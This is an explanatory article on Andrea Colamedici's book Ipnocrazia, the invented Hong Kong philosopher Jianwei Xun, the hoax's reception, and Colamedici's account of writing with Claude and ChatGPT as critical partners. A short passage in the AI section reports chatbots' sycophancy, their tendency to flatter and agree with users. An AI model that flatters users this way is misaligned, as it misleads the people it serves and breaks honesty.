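# Andrea Colamedici's defense of Ipnocrazia as an experiment in perception and manipulation

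## The book, its invented author and the disclosure

*Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy* in English) is a short Italian essay about how power manipulates people's perception of reality. The Roman publisher Tlon released it in January 2025 as the first book by Jianwei Xun, presented as a young philosopher from Hong Kong. In early April 2025 the Italian weekly L'Espresso and the French journal Le Grand Continent revealed that Andrea Colamedici, supposedly the book's translator, had invented Xun and written the text with the help of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Colamedici has since defended the false author as an experiment that put the book's thesis into practice, and his way of writing as thinking with AI rather than letting AI do the thinking.

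Colamedici, a philosopher, essayist and publisher, was born in Rome in 1987. He founded Tlon with Maura Gancitano in 2014. According to his biography on the company's site, they run a publishing house, festivals and two bookshops. He also teaches "prompt thinking", a course in philosophical dialogue with generative AI, at a design school in Rome.

### The thesis

Hypnocracy is the book's name for a regime that governs by keeping people in a permanent trance. It does this through a constant supply of competing stories and has little need of police or prohibitions. *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time* (Xun, 2026), an extract that the Canadian magazine The Walrus printed from the English edition, calls it "the first regime that operates directly on consciousness".

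The book's "trance" is mostly a metaphor, but the opening chapter describes some of how it works. The Italian literary blog Nazione Indiana previewed the chapter's first pages in *IPNOCRAZIA. Trump, Musk e la nuova architettura della realtà* (2024). The most visible technique is repetition. A less visible one is rhythm: alarm alternates with calm and emergencies with distractions, much as a hypnotist varies his voice, so that people's attention never settles. Information overload tires people and makes them more open to suggestion. New claims arrive gradually, each surrounded by familiar things that make it acceptable. According to the book, social media companies supply much of this. Tlon's *Hypnocracy*, the publisher's page, explains the book's coinage "algorithmic edging" as the way platforms keep users waiting for satisfactions that never quite come.

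The argument centres on the contrast between a censor, who takes statements out of circulation, and a hypnocratic ruler, who puts more in. Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, quotes a summary from the publisher's material in which control works "not by repressing truth, but by multiplying narratives" until no fixed point remains. No false story has to prevail, because when there are many stories, each with its own facts and experts, no single version carries much authority, including the true one.

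Ipnocrazia is inconsistent about whether truth still exists. According to the opening chapter, there is no longer any true or false, only endless possibilities. According to the milder version in the Walrus extract, objective reality still exists, but people have lost the ability to experience it together and agree on it. The milder version is easier to believe, and it is the one that fits what happened later, since a journalist could establish as a plain fact that Jianwei Xun does not exist.

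Ipnocrazia argues that people who disagree about QAnon (the American conspiracy theory), or about whether hospitals were full during the pandemic, have enough information but live in different "reality systems", and that fact-checking only strengthens their beliefs. Psychologists can test whether correction has that effect, but the extract offers only examples, not data. The reviewer for the Italian magazine MOW, who took Xun for a real person, pointed out that the book has no notes and said it belongs with manifestos.

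AI models matter to the argument because they can produce versions endlessly. A chatbot can answer the same question many times, and each answer can be plausible and coherent even though some contradict others. The extract also describes a "meta-trance", in which people know that they are talking to a machine. This knowledge ought to break the trance but is supposed to deepen it.

Donald Trump and Elon Musk are the book's two main cases, the "priests" of the new order. Trump empties language by repeating words until they lose any particular meaning and keep only their pull. Musk does the opposite, filling people's imaginations with promises that don't come true, so that they are always waiting for the next one. Both announce a crisis (imaginary invasions for Trump, an AI apocalypse for Musk) and then offer themselves as the way out. Exposing their contradictions doesn't hurt them, because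 their followers take every exposure as further proof that they are genuine. Opponents who spend their days reacting to them are in the trance too. The two men don't need to convince everyone, because a critical mass of entranced people changes the conditions for everyone else.

This claim is hard to test. If agreement, criticism and exposure all confirm the trance, hardly any behaviour could show that somebody is outside it.

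On this view, the remedy is "perceptual sovereignty" rather than more facts. Tlon defines it as the ability to keep "a core of autonomy in the perception of reality". A person who has it can move between reality systems without dissolving into any of them, a skill the book calls "reality literacy". A companion idea, "dark resistance", means living in the cracks of the system and staying opaque to it without attacking it directly. MOW quotes a passage on what seems to be the same idea, called invisible resistance. In that passage, the aim is to become unreadable to algorithms, and the method's strength lies in using hypnocracy's own technique, the endless multiplication of reality, for subversion.

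That passage amounts to permission for a hoax, since an invented philosopher adds one more reality to those that already exist. Colamedici pointed out in his translator's note that one of the very few admirable examples in the book, Luther Blissett, is Italian. Artists and activists shared that name in the 1990s to plant false stories in the press. The definitions are less helpful on how an ordinary reader might acquire perceptual sovereignty, because none of them includes a way to tell a core of autonomy from the mere feeling of having one.

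### The invented author

Colamedici told the Argentine daily El Cronista that the name of his invented author, "Jianwei Xun", can be read as "the builder of narratives". He said he chose Hong Kong as Xun's birthplace because it is border territory, part of the East and yet very Western.

Heos.it's *Ipnocrazia*, a book notice of 28 January 2025, gives Xun's official biography, describing him as a cultural analyst and philosopher with a background in political philosophy and media studies at the University of Dublin, who had spent years advising global institutions on "strategic narratives" before he turned to writing. The notice calls the book his debut but also his first to appear in Italian translation, which suggests that there might be others elsewhere. Limón (2025), in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, an article in El País, quotes nearly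 the same biography from a profile on Academia.edu, a site where researchers share papers, though the profile calls the university "Dublin University". Xun also had a publication on that site and a website with contact details for interviews and events, and was said to live in Berlin. Terzogiornale, an Italian online paper, adds that he had a Wikipedia page. Anyone could in principle have checked the Dublin studies, but not the advisory work, because the institutions were unnamed.

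Colamedici himself held a research fellowship at the University of Foggia in 2024–2025, on AI and systems of thought. Tlon describes his project there as centred on the Xun experiment and the origins of the book.

Colamedici has since played down the biography. He told El Cronista that he had not invented a story for Xun and had never called him a university professor, and that Xun was only a name, an empty container into which each reader projected something. He is right about the professorship, as far as the published biographies go. But they give Xun a place of study, a former profession and a city of residence, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account because these details make a story, if a thin one.

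Le Figaro interviewed Xun, according to El Cronista, and Le Grand Continent published a twenty-page essay under his name in a printed volume. Reviewers believed he was real. Cimatti (2025), in *Svegliarsi dall’Ipnocrazia*, a review for the Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero, introduced him as a media theorist from Hong Kong and was relieved to finally find someone who neither complained about AI nor feared it.

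In the translator's note, which Nazione Indiana printed in full under his name, Colamedici praised his own work in the voice of a disinterested reader. He wrote that he had immediately recognized it as something rare, a text that shows the inner workings of the present where others only photograph it. He reported that some people already regarded the very young Xun as the heir of Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, and others as the heir of Byung-Chul Han, the Korean-born critic of digital society. Tlon had not yet released the book, so it is hard to see who these admirers could have been. Colamedici also said that the book takes Xun's thinking beyond both of them, because it rejects technological pessimism and nostalgia for a golden age of objective truth.

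The translation was also fictional. Tlon says that Colamedici translated the book from English, but since the disclosure he has named only himself and the AI models as its makers, which leaves no foreign author for him to have translated. When The Walrus ran its extract in January 2026, it acknowledged in a postscript that Xun does not exist but still credited Colamedici as translator at the bottom.

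In hindsight, the names of Tlon and the book's series were hints. Tlon's name recalls "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius", a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a secret society invents a planet so thoroughly that the real world begins to give way to it. The series is called Hrönir, which is the story's word for objects that come into being because somebody expects to find them.

The English edition describes an experiment that closely resembles the Ipnocrazia affair. Xun opens the Walrus extract with this experiment, which dates from December 2023 and was run by researchers at the Freie Universität Berlin, led by one Marcus Heidemann. They wrote a philosophical book about media manipulation, partly with AI, and published it under the name of an invented Japanese academic, Hiroshi Tanaka. Thirty volunteers watched the story spread or helped spread it. Critics reviewed the book and scholars cited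 it. After six months, some of the volunteers half believed in Tanaka although they knew he was fictional. At the end, the researchers revealed everything at a public event.

The Berlin experiment reads like evidence, with an institution, a date and a number of participants. In the postscript, Colamedici explains that Tanaka and his book don't exist either, and that "Hypnocracy is the real Berlin experiment". The title of Tanaka's book, *Die digitale Dämmerzustand*, has the wrong German article, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. The most concrete support for the thesis in the extract is therefore fictional, and a reader who wants to know whether narratives really spread this way has to look at what happened to *Ipnocrazia* itself.

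### From the preview to the later editions

Ipnocrazia reached Italian bookshops on 15 January 2025, according to El Cronista. Capra also gives January 2025, and on 8 December 2024 Nazione Indiana announced a preview that day at Più libri più liberi, the Rome fair for small publishers, with the release to follow on 15 January. Tlon puts the publication in January 2024 and the first international attention in the spring of that year. Neither date can be right, and Tlon itself lists the book under 2025 in Colamedici's biography. The error matters for judging the experiment, because Xun lasted eleven weeks in the bookshops, not the well over a year that Tlon's dates imply.

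Colamedici told the Argentine daily La Nación (2025) that the book's first printing was 70 numbered copies. El Cronista reported three reprints in a month.

On 4 April 2025 the journalist Sabina Minardi reported in L'Espresso that Xun did not exist and that Colamedici was behind him. The same day, Le Grand Continent published an interview in which "Xun" explained who he was. Its *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025) repeats the key reply that Xun is a "device", created collaboratively in a dialogue between Colamedici and generative AI models. EFE's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), a Spanish news agency report, traces the story to Minardi's doubts about the writing and her attempt to contact the author. Colamedici has said that he scheduled the revelation himself, and the two versions remain in dispute.

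By 7 April somebody had rewritten Xun's website. Limón found that it now presented him as "a distributed philosophical entity" that had emerged in late 2024 from the interaction of human and artificial intelligence. The new text acknowledged that Xun had been "initially introduced to the world as a Hong Kong-born philosopher based in Berlin", but not who had introduced him that way. It dated the revelation to spring 2025 without mentioning L'Espresso, and the site still listed contact details for interviews.

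After the disclosure in April 2025, Colamedici went on publishing as "Jianwei Xun", but he now used the name for the joint product of himself and the AI models rather than for a man from Hong Kong. Foreign editions came out after the disclosure. The Spanish publisher Rosamerón already had the book on pre-sale at the time, and Francesch Itxart (2025) reviewed the 118-page edition that summer in *El món de la postveritat*. In *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*, Lacroix (2025) told the readers of Philosophie magazine that astonishment at the book's origin and reception had led the magazine to buy the French rights. Sutherland House published the English edition, also in 2025.

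*hypnocracy* (Xun, 2025), an essay in the autumn/winter issue of Purple Magazine, carries an author's note that openly describes Xun as an entity created by Colamedici and language models. Colamedici told El Cronista that he had already written a second Xun book, on thinking in prompts. He was still explaining the first one in December 2026, when *Hipnocracia* (2026), in the Chilean online newspaper El Mostrador, presented him in connection with the science and ideas festival Congreso Futuro as the philosopher who created a fictitious author with AI to warn of its dangers.

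## The claim that the hoax proved the book's thesis

Colamedici's main defence of the false author, which can be called the performative proof, is that the public's response to him demonstrated the book's account of manipulation. He told La Nación that he had wanted to go beyond a theoretical description of how stories spread, and thought he needed "a practical demonstration", a meta-experiment that embodied the processes he was writing about. In April 2025, he described the project to Anna Lagos of WIRED as "a philosophical experiment, a performance". Publicity for the book, which Capra quotes, makes the stronger claim that the book is now also a "performative demonstration" of the mechanisms that manipulate reality.

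Colamedici has not set the argument out step by step. Pieced together from his interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. According to *Ipnocrazia*, people in the digital age accept things as real because a story circulates and others accept it, whether or not it is true.
2. Jianwei Xun did not exist. He was, as Colamedici told El Cronista, an empty container into which each person projected something.
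3. Journalists, critics and academics nevertheless took him for a real philosopher and spread his ideas.
4. They did so because of the mechanisms that the book describes.

Conclusion: the reception of *Ipnocrazia* shows that the book is right about manipulation.

Nobody disputes that Xun was fictional, though "empty" is not quite accurate, since he had a published biography. Many people believed he was real. It is less clear why they did, or whether their reasons had much to do with hypnocracy.

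### The evidence from the reception

The best-documented case began in Cannes on 14 February 2025, at a roundtable on AI and democracy. Limón reports that Gianluca Misuraca, who works on technology diplomacy as a vice president at Inspiring Futures, presented the idea of hypnocracy there. Cecilia Danesi, a researcher at the Pontifical University of Salamanca, took it up and spoke of a "digital dictatorship". On 26 March El País published an article that drew on both of them and on parts of the book, alongside a genuine study from Munich and Oxford of attitudes to content moderation in ten countries. An invented philosopher had reached a national daily in under six weeks, through a conference speaker the newspaper had no particular reason to distrust. The newspaper later withdrew the article.

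This is good evidence for part of Colamedici's argument. At each step, people relied on somebody else having taken Xun seriously. The same thing happened in France with the interview in Le Figaro and the essay in Le Grand Continent. Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, wrote that academics at the Paris business school HEC had cited the book in scientific articles, although the passage that Limón quotes names neither the academics nor the articles. Press accounts also reported that President Emmanuel Macron had taken an interest, but El Cronista mentions only interest in French political circles, which is much weaker evidence than a published review.

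The commercial figures are less impressive than they sound. The three reprints that El Cronista counts followed a first printing of only 70 numbered copies, so they need not have been large. Sales had reached about 5,000 copies by late April 2025, a respectable number for a first essay from a small publisher, but newspapers had been writing about the hoax for three weeks by then, and some buyers must have known about it. In May, the sinologist Victor Mair wrote of "thousands of copies" in Language Log's *Jianwei Xun*. According to EFE, the book's promoters or admirers (EFE does not specify which) were presenting it as "book of the year" in January, when it had been on sale for about two weeks.

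Only what happened before 4 April counts toward the performative proof, because after that date nobody was under the illusion. This excludes the coverage Tlon lists in the New York Times, Le Monde, Télérama and WIRED, since all four headlines are about the deception. It also excludes the sale of the French rights to Philosophie magazine, which bought them partly out of astonishment at the book's origin. The Spanish translation is better evidence. The edition that Rosamerón produced in collaboration with Tlon has a typesetting stamp of 27 March, eight days before the disclosure, and credits the text to Xun. Unless Colamedici had privately told Rosamerón the truth, the publisher had paid for the translation believing that Xun was a real philosopher.

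Colamedici himself was most interested in the word "hypnocracy". He told La Nación that commentators had begun to use it to interpret fake news, deepfakes and the communication of leaders such as Trump, Giorgia Meloni and Javier Milei, and that it had entered the French Wiktionnaire. Anyone can edit the Wiktionnaire, so an entry there proves little. The commentators' use of the word is more significant, but it's awkward for him because they may simply find the term useful.

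### The Berlin experiment

The chapter on the Berlin experiment is the closest *Ipnocrazia* comes to presenting data, and it contains a small version of the performative proof. In Xun's account, the researchers invented a Japanese academic, Hiroshi Tanaka, and recruited volunteers through a public call for an unspecified "social experiment". They divided the volunteers into "observers", who kept records, and "amplifiers", who in some cases helped spread the story without revealing what it was. Readers traded theories about Tanaka's identity, and discussion groups formed spontaneously. The researchers concluded that stories are easy to build and spread, that other people's acceptance plays a crucial part in what passes for truth, and that people will fill the gaps in an incomplete story without being asked. Xun also says the episode "demonstrated the theories contained in the book", meaning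 Tanaka's book on media manipulation.

None of this took place. Colamedici's postscript concedes that Tanaka's book is fictional, so critics had nothing to review and scholars had nothing to cite. Tanaka's own non-existence would not be enough to disprove the story, because in it the researchers made him up. The first Italian readers cannot have had the postscript, since it would also have revealed that Xun was invented.

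One of those readers was the philosopher Felice Cimatti, who reviewed *Ipnocrazia* for Doppiozero on 28 February 2025. Cimatti found the Berlin chapter particularly interesting, quoted its description of the study, and referred readers to the book for more. He then searched the internet and found nothing about the experiment. He reported that neither Heidemann, its supposed leader, nor Tanaka seemed to really exist, and asked in brackets what "really" could still mean.

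So he had caught the fabrication five weeks before L'Espresso published, and he told his readers. He decided that Xun was playing with the reader, asking people not to believe the book's own theses, because a book that denies any objective viewpoint can't claim to have one. An invented study in a work of non-fiction would normally count against its author, but he took this one as a sign of Xun's subtlety and still believed Xun was a real person.

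Cimatti is also the clearest case of projection. He suggested that thinkers from the East may be in fashion because they can candidly "discover" things that the West found out millennia ago and forgot. He took the book's epilogue as a sign of how much Xun came from a world without Descartes's division between mind and body, but Colamedici, a Roman publisher, had produced it with two American chatbots. A week after the disclosure, La Nación described Xun as Korean.

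But the same review is hard to read as the work of a man in a trance. Cimatti checked a source and noticed that the book had no bibliography. He wrote that its thesis was not really original, that it was in many ways a postmodern version of Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*, and that Plato had made the point even earlier with his cave. He liked the book's attempt to imagine forms of resistance that people could practise, and he gave his reasons. Planted documents can fool people who are not hypnotized, and a search for Xun might well have reassured him, because Xun, unlike Tanaka, had a website and an Academia.edu profile.

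The Berlin chapter's one strength as evidence is that it was in print before the critics responded, and some of it came true. There were reviews, a debate and, if Carelli is right, academic citations. The chapter could be called a forecast, but it has no numbers and doesn't describe what failure would look like. The forecaster also owned the publishing house and could do a lot to bring the result about. Even the fictional researchers had no comparison group, since everyone they studied encountered the same book under the same false name. Their observers would at least have kept records, while the interviews with La Nación and El Cronista mention no equivalent in the real case.

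### What the false name contributed

If Tlon had released the same text in January 2025 as an essay by Andrea Colamedici, written with Claude and ChatGPT, critics might have ignored it, in which case Xun's name accounted for much of the attention it received. They might also have liked it about as much. There is no way to tell, because only one version came out. Colamedici told El Cronista that people who read the book before 4 April had one experience and that later readers necessarily have a different one. That is surely true, but nobody measured either experience, and the later readers have also seen news coverage of the hoax.

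No one counted the people the hoax failed to fool. Some editors presumably looked at the book and passed, and some readers got bored. A few were suspicious, including the Hong Kong-based writer Laura Ruggeri, who said so early. The successes are documented because they led to articles, but an editor who puts a book aside leaves no record. The list of successes could look the same even if only twenty people in a thousand were taken in.

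A simpler explanation for the book's success is that people liked the idea. In its report on the disclosure, the Argentine newspaper La Voz attributed the book's citations mainly to analysts who found the concept of hypnocracy valuable. Colamedici similarly told El Cronista that many readers had said something like "yes, that's it, it's hypnocracy, I understand". His account describes readers recognising something in the concept, and the author's purported Hong Kong birthplace has no obvious role in it.

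Colamedici told La Nación that the book's theses are here to stay and that the disclosure has amplified them. He believes in them, and it would hurt him if people who had appreciated them now thought less of them because of where they came from. This is a reasonable thing for an author to want, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hoax proved the book's thesis. If the theses are good whoever signs them, readers who accepted them in February may have had good reasons, and then the reception is not an example of manipulation. If readers accepted them because of the signature, they ought to reconsider now, which he hopes they won't do.

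Colamedici could answer that the manipulation concerned Xun's existence, not the book's theses. That answer is coherent, but it means the hoax proved much less. People believed that a philosopher existed because a publisher had printed his name and biography on a book. Almost everyone forms beliefs about authors this way, and those beliefs are almost always true.

A commenter on Language Log brought up the Sokal affair, the best-known hoax of this type. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to publish a paper he had deliberately filled with nonsense. Its acceptance reflected badly on the editors because the content was worthless and Sokal knew it. Colamedici can't fault his reviewers in the same way, because he thinks what they praised is correct.

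Source credibility is the extent to which people believe a statement because of who is supposed to have made it. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects and the influence of religiosity*, asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate two passages of profound-sounding gibberish, one attributed to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. Using gibberish separated the effect of the name from the effect of the text, since neither passage had an argument that could persuade. About 76 per cent of participants put the scientist's gibberish at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, against 55 per cent for the guru's. The scientist had the advantage in every country, though a smaller one among more religious people.

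So Colamedici is right that names matter. But the guru's 55 per cent shows that most of the credit people gave the scientist did not depend on the scientist. Had the team tested only the scientist, they could have announced that three quarters of people will credit nonsense from an authority. The Xun affair tested only one name, with no second name for comparison, and produced no percentages.

The comparison is limited because the participants read only a couple of sentences, not a book, and were not professional critics. Hoogeveen's team also compared two kinds of authority, whereas the question about Xun is whether an exotic unknown did better than an Italian publisher with two chatbots would have done. Researchers could test this by giving several hundred readers the same chapter, telling a random half that a Hong Kong philosopher wrote it and the rest the truth, and comparing the ratings.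 They would then explain the deception to everyone, which would take an afternoon rather than eleven weeks.

Even a large difference would not establish hypnocracy. Psychologists have studied source credibility since at least the middle of the last century, well before social media. Source credibility gives some speakers more authority than others, and in a hypnocracy competing stories are supposed to have worn that authority away. The hoax depended on that authority. Readers trusted a publisher, a newspaper trusted a conference speaker, and only one story about who Xun was circulated until the end.

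The way the hoax ended doesn't fit the theory either. According to the book, correcting people only strengthens their commitment to their own "reality system". But L'Espresso corrected the record on 4 April, and within days El País had withdrawn its article and Xun's own website had changed its story. Nobody seems to have gone on believing that Xun was real. This was an easy correction because few people had any stake in his existence, and political beliefs may well be harder to correct. Still, if the affair is an experiment on whether debunking works, the result is evidence against the book's claim.

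Cooley (2025) argues instead, in *Authored Intelligence*, that the scandal shows people are more disturbed by the thought of AI as an author than by media manipulation that undermines their grip on reality. She uses Michel Foucault's idea of the "author-function", the way an author's name classifies texts and sets readers' expectations, much as a brand does. This gives Colamedici some support, because it explains how a name with so little behind it could influence a reader like Cimatti. But she bases her main conclusion on the anger after the disclosure, while Colamedici bases his on the credulity before it, and neither has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

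### Whether any result could have counted against it

Xun writes that Trump and Musk turn "every unmasking into proof of authenticity". Colamedici's book was itself unmasked in April 2025, and its supporters responded much as the followers it describes do. Colamedici said the disclosure had strengthened the book's theses. In June, Le Grand Continent advertised a public discussion by asking whether the absence of a human author made the hypothesis even more right. The psychotherapists Mammini and Giaccone (2026), in *Recensioni*, a review section of the Italian hypnosis journal Ipnosi, compared the book to the Banksy picture that partly shredded itself after its sale at Sotheby's in 2018. They wrote that the revelation had given the book more explanatory weight rather than discrediting it, and had made it proof of the processes it describes. They discussed Xun for pages as if he were a real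 author, disclosed the hoax only in their last section, and ended by calling *Ipnocrazia* a "false" book that tells the truth.

Mammini and Giaccone had noticed the problem a few paragraphs earlier, when they complained that the theory seems dogmatic and closed because it traces every phenomenon back to hypnosis. They did not apply this criticism to the hoax, but it fits. Critics' praise for the book counted as evidence that narratives take hold easily, but attacks could have counted as well, because the book treats even opponents as part of the trance. Silence would have been the most damaging outcome, but the theory's account of exhausted, overloaded readers could explain that too. And the publisher would have been unlikely to publicize the hoax if the book had sold only 70 copies.

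A modest version of the claim is true: a small publisher can pass off an invented philosopher as real, in several countries, for about eleven weeks. This could have failed if somebody had exposed Xun in January or if no newspaper had noticed him, but neither happened. The result is useful to know, especially for editors. In December 2026, El Mostrador was still making a far grander claim, telling readers that the experiment had revealed the fragility of our perception of reality in the digital age.

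Colamedici replied to part of this when El Cronista put it to him that a book about resisting hypnocracy had used hypnocratic methods. He said that this both was and wasn't a contradiction: "It's a paradox, to be specific." He thinks paradox is useful today because people need to see how absurd their situation is, and a writer should use whatever will show them. In his view, telling the truth is not enough, because it changes nothing if the listeners are asleep. He meant Xun as a device of estrangement, to make people notice how much they take for granted.

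This is a good defence of a performance. Art doesn't require control groups, and a reader who believed in Xun in March and felt foolish in April may have learned something that an essay on credulity would not have taught. But the defence addresses only the charge of inconsistency, and the objections about comparison groups and uncounted sceptics remain. It also assumes what is in dispute, that the public is asleep and plain statements don't reach it. Yet the readers who realised how much they had taken for granted did so because a journalist told them plainly that Jianwei Xun did not exist.

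## AI as a partner in thinking, not a ghostwriter

Colamedici also defends how he wrote *Ipnocrazia*, saying he used Claude and ChatGPT as opponents to make him think harder, not to write the book for him. This argument doesn't depend on the false name, since he could have worked the same way and published the book under his own name. It also concerns far more people than the invention of a philosopher does, because many people now write with chatbots.

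### How he worked

Colamedici gave his fullest account of the method to La Nación in April 2025. He started alone, with reflections on contemporary life that continued those in his earlier books. He then submitted them to both models and held long conversations with each, asking them above all to question his claims. He also set the two models' positions against each other, so he was critiquing their arguments as well as his own. He compared this to Socrates's maieutics, drawing ideas out of people by questioning them, and called it a "contrastive" use of AI.

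Contrastive use means asking AI models to attack one's ideas instead of confirming or writing them. Colamedici gave El Cronista the example of a good request in which an author shows the model a passage and asks what doesn't work and where it could be better. The author then decides what to change. Colamedici told La Nación that getting a consistent style from this process was one of the hard parts.

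Colamedici's main example is the word "hypnocracy". He wanted a name for a new form of political domination, and he thought people used "fascism" so often that they had started to say "OK, fascism, enough" and stop thinking about the matter. So he asked ChatGPT and Claude to break his concepts and go beyond him, and the word came out of those conversations. He says he can't tell whether he or the machine came up with it.

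The story is a slightly odd illustration of contrastive use. The critical step was rejecting the word "fascism", and Colamedici seems to have done that before he consulted anyone. The conversations produced a name, and chatbots can suggest names by the dozen. He has not said what objections or alternatives the models produced, or what he gave up as a result. The new word may also have the fault he found in the old one, since the instant recognition that many readers reported to him is very close to "OK, fascism, enough".

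### Why he would not let the models write

Some of his reasons come from teaching. According to a New York Times report excerpted on the blog Delight Springs (2025), he often meets two extreme reactions, with many students wanting to rely exclusively on tools like ChatGPT and many teachers thinking AI is inherently wrong. He told the newspaper that he meant the book to show the danger of "cognitive apathy", which could develop if people delegate their thinking to machines and neglect their own judgement.

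Another reason is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter the user. Colamedici explains it commercially: the user is a customer, and the company wants the customer pampered. "But this is the opposite of thinking," he told El Cronista. (The newspaper prints his term as "psicofansia" and explains it as a coinage about the need for psychological confirmation. He was speaking Italian, and probably just said "sycophancy".)

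Colamedici sees a larger danger in delegation itself. He told La Nación that people who use AI badly may hand over to a machine the most important thing they have, the exercise of thought. If whole societies do so, he expects people's thinking to become dangerously alike. His remedy is "cognitive sovereignty", which means keeping some room for autonomous thought as humans and machines grow closer. He says the idea comes from *Ipnocrazia*, although Tlon's list of the book's key concepts has "perceptual sovereignty" instead. The new term shifts the focus from how people perceive reality to how they think. It is also a bit more practical, because contrastive use gives readers something they can do.

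Colamedici is harsh about the companies whose products he used. In the same interview he called the tools predatory and said they had begun as non-profit scientific projects and turned into gigantic machines for making money that could easily manipulate the masses. That is roughly OpenAI's history, but Anthropic was a company from the start. Colamedici also objected that people use image generators to plunder the work of living and dead artists without paying them, and argued that society can't leave AI in its vital sectors to private firms whose power keeps growing.

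Contrastive use requires long conversations with two commercial chatbots, so anyone who follows Colamedici's advice becomes a heavier user of both. He answers this objection with a line borrowed from the video artist Nam June Paik, about knowing technology in order to hate it better. That justifies studying the products but does little to address who owns them, and he did not tell La Nación who should run AI instead.

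### The second book

Colamedici expanded the method into a second book under Xun's name, which he told El Cronista would come out in Italy at the end of February 2026. The English edition, *Prompt Thinking* (Xun, 2026), is a 162-page hardback from Polity Press with a listed publication date of 20 February. The e-book followed on 13 April. According to its description, *Prompt Thinking* offers a "third way" between treating AI as a saviour and as a threat, in which people talk to AI consciously and keep their intellectual autonomy. The subtitle, *A Critique of Generative Reason*, alludes to Kant.

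*Ipnocrazia* came out of conversations with two models. The new book has a chapter on each of three: "ChatGPT, the Dying Animal", "DeepSeek and Karl Marx" (DeepSeek is a Chinese model) and "Claude, Inhabiting the Generative Dialogue". The media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove endorsed the book for keeping "human autonomy at the core". He isn't a disinterested judge, since Tlon's research page, *Thinking the present*, lists him on the scientific committee of an AI research centre in Rome, and Colamedici is the committee's president.

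On 26 March 2026 Colamedici lectured on the book at John Cabot University in Rome. According to *Prompt Thinking* (2026), a report by the Roman art publisher NERO, he defined prompt thinking as "the art of formulating questions that generate thought, not just answers". He warned that people who use AI as an exoskeleton will suffer "cognitive atrophy", and said the greatest risk is losing the will to think. He also borrowed Freud's idea of wounds to human vanity. In his account, Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away its claim to special creation, and generative AI now shows that people aren't the only ones who can write poems or paint. Drawing on Marx, he said this could be an opportunity, but only if society frees the technology from its present owners.

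The lecture's main new concept was the "Oversubject", Xun's name for a thought that neither a human nor an AI system could produce alone. It comes from the tension between the two and belongs to neither. Colamedici had described the same experience to La Nación a year earlier, when he said he could no longer attribute some intuitions to himself or to the AI. The experience is believable, and anyone who has written with another person has probably had it, but co-authors don't usually attribute an idea to a third thinker because they forget which of them had it.

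### What outsiders can check

Colamedici's account of the division of labour rests almost entirely on his word. He describes the conversations in interviews, but neither the interviews nor Tlon's pages on the project refer readers to any published prompts, transcripts or drafts. The records may well exist, since both ChatGPT and Claude keep a user's past conversations unless the user deletes them. If he released his first draft, the models' objections and the final text for even one chapter, readers could see whether the objections changed the argument or only the wording.

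In April 2025, Colamedici told La Nación that he was in the early stages of developing "co-cognition protocols", more structured and rigorous procedures that researchers and artists could use to explore working with AI.

For now the best evidence is the finished text, and it is mixed. Either model would almost certainly have corrected the faulty German in the title of Tanaka's imaginary book if Colamedici had asked it to check, though he may have left the mistake in as a clue. A more serious weakness is that hardly anything could count against the theory. Any competent critic would raise this, and human reviewers did. If Colamedici really asked two models to destroy his ideas, they probably raised it too, and he kept the theory as it was, which he was entitled to do. But without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether he considered strong objections and rejected them or never received any.

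After the disclosure, the Italian magazine MOW argued that Colamedici had merely written a pamphlet and tidied it up with AI. It compared his exchanges with the AI to talking to a mirror whose reflection was slightly distorted and probably more encyclopedic than he was. The article notes that anyone who had followed Tlon over the years would recognise the book's ideas, and that Byung-Chul Han had published similar ones. It considers only the punchy style and the trick with AI new.

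On the mirror view, the ideas were already Colamedici's, so he can't have delegated them to a machine. But this also means the models added little, which greatly weakens the claim that the book contains thoughts neither side could have had alone. MOW bases its view on the book's resemblance to earlier work, which readers can check for themselves, but that resemblance doesn't rule out that the models improved the arguments.

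The same article says that Giorgiomaria Cornelio, a young author published by Tlon, was involved in the project, but doesn't specify what he did. Colamedici's usual account includes only one human. MOW suggests thinking of Xun as a collective, like Luther Blissett or its successor Wu Ming, a group of Italian novelists who publish under one name.

### Who wrote *Ipnocrazia*

Since the disclosure, Colamedici and his publishers have described the authorship in several ways. When El Cronista asked who wrote the book, he answered "Jianwei Xun", explaining that a human and artificial intelligences had written it together. He told La Nación that Xun is a "collective name" and emphatically not a philosopher generated by AI, which would have only patterns from other people's texts and no lived experience. In Le Grand Continent, Xun is described as a "device", in French *dispositif*, Michel Foucault's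 term for an arrangement of institutions, practices and ways of speaking that shapes what people do.

Tlon treats the authorship more conventionally. Its page on the book has a joint byline for Jianwei Xun and Andrea Colamedici, and credits the writing to Colamedici "in collaboration with artificial intelligence". His biography on the company's site lists *Ipnocrazia* among his own works, "as Jianwei Xun", the way a publisher would list a book under a pen name. The Italian audiobook, released on 18 July 2025, is listed on the audiobook service Storytel with the copyright given to Colamedici and a separate line for the company that made the recording. At the other extreme, the bookseller Feltrinelli's author note calls Xun the first declared "non-human" author in Italian publishing and states that AI wrote the book, a description Colamedici rejects.

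Most of his statements are compatible. A person can write a book with the help of AI, use a pen name for the collaboration and be unable to remember where a particular word came from. The copyright line doesn't contradict this, because a chatbot can't own anything. Italian copyright law protects human work, and since October 2025 it has explicitly included work made with AI tools, provided it results from the author's own intellectual effort. He therefore has a reason to stress his own share when claiming copyright and the models' share when telling the story of Xun.

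Colamedici's claims about what the models contributed are harder to reconcile. He told El Cronista that he could have written a similar book alone, but that only the collaboration could have produced this one. Nearly any author with an editor could say the same. The author's note in Purple Magazine goes much further, crediting Xun with "ways of thinking that neither could produce alone". If Colamedici could have written a similar book alone, the models changed the book without making a new kind of thinking possible.

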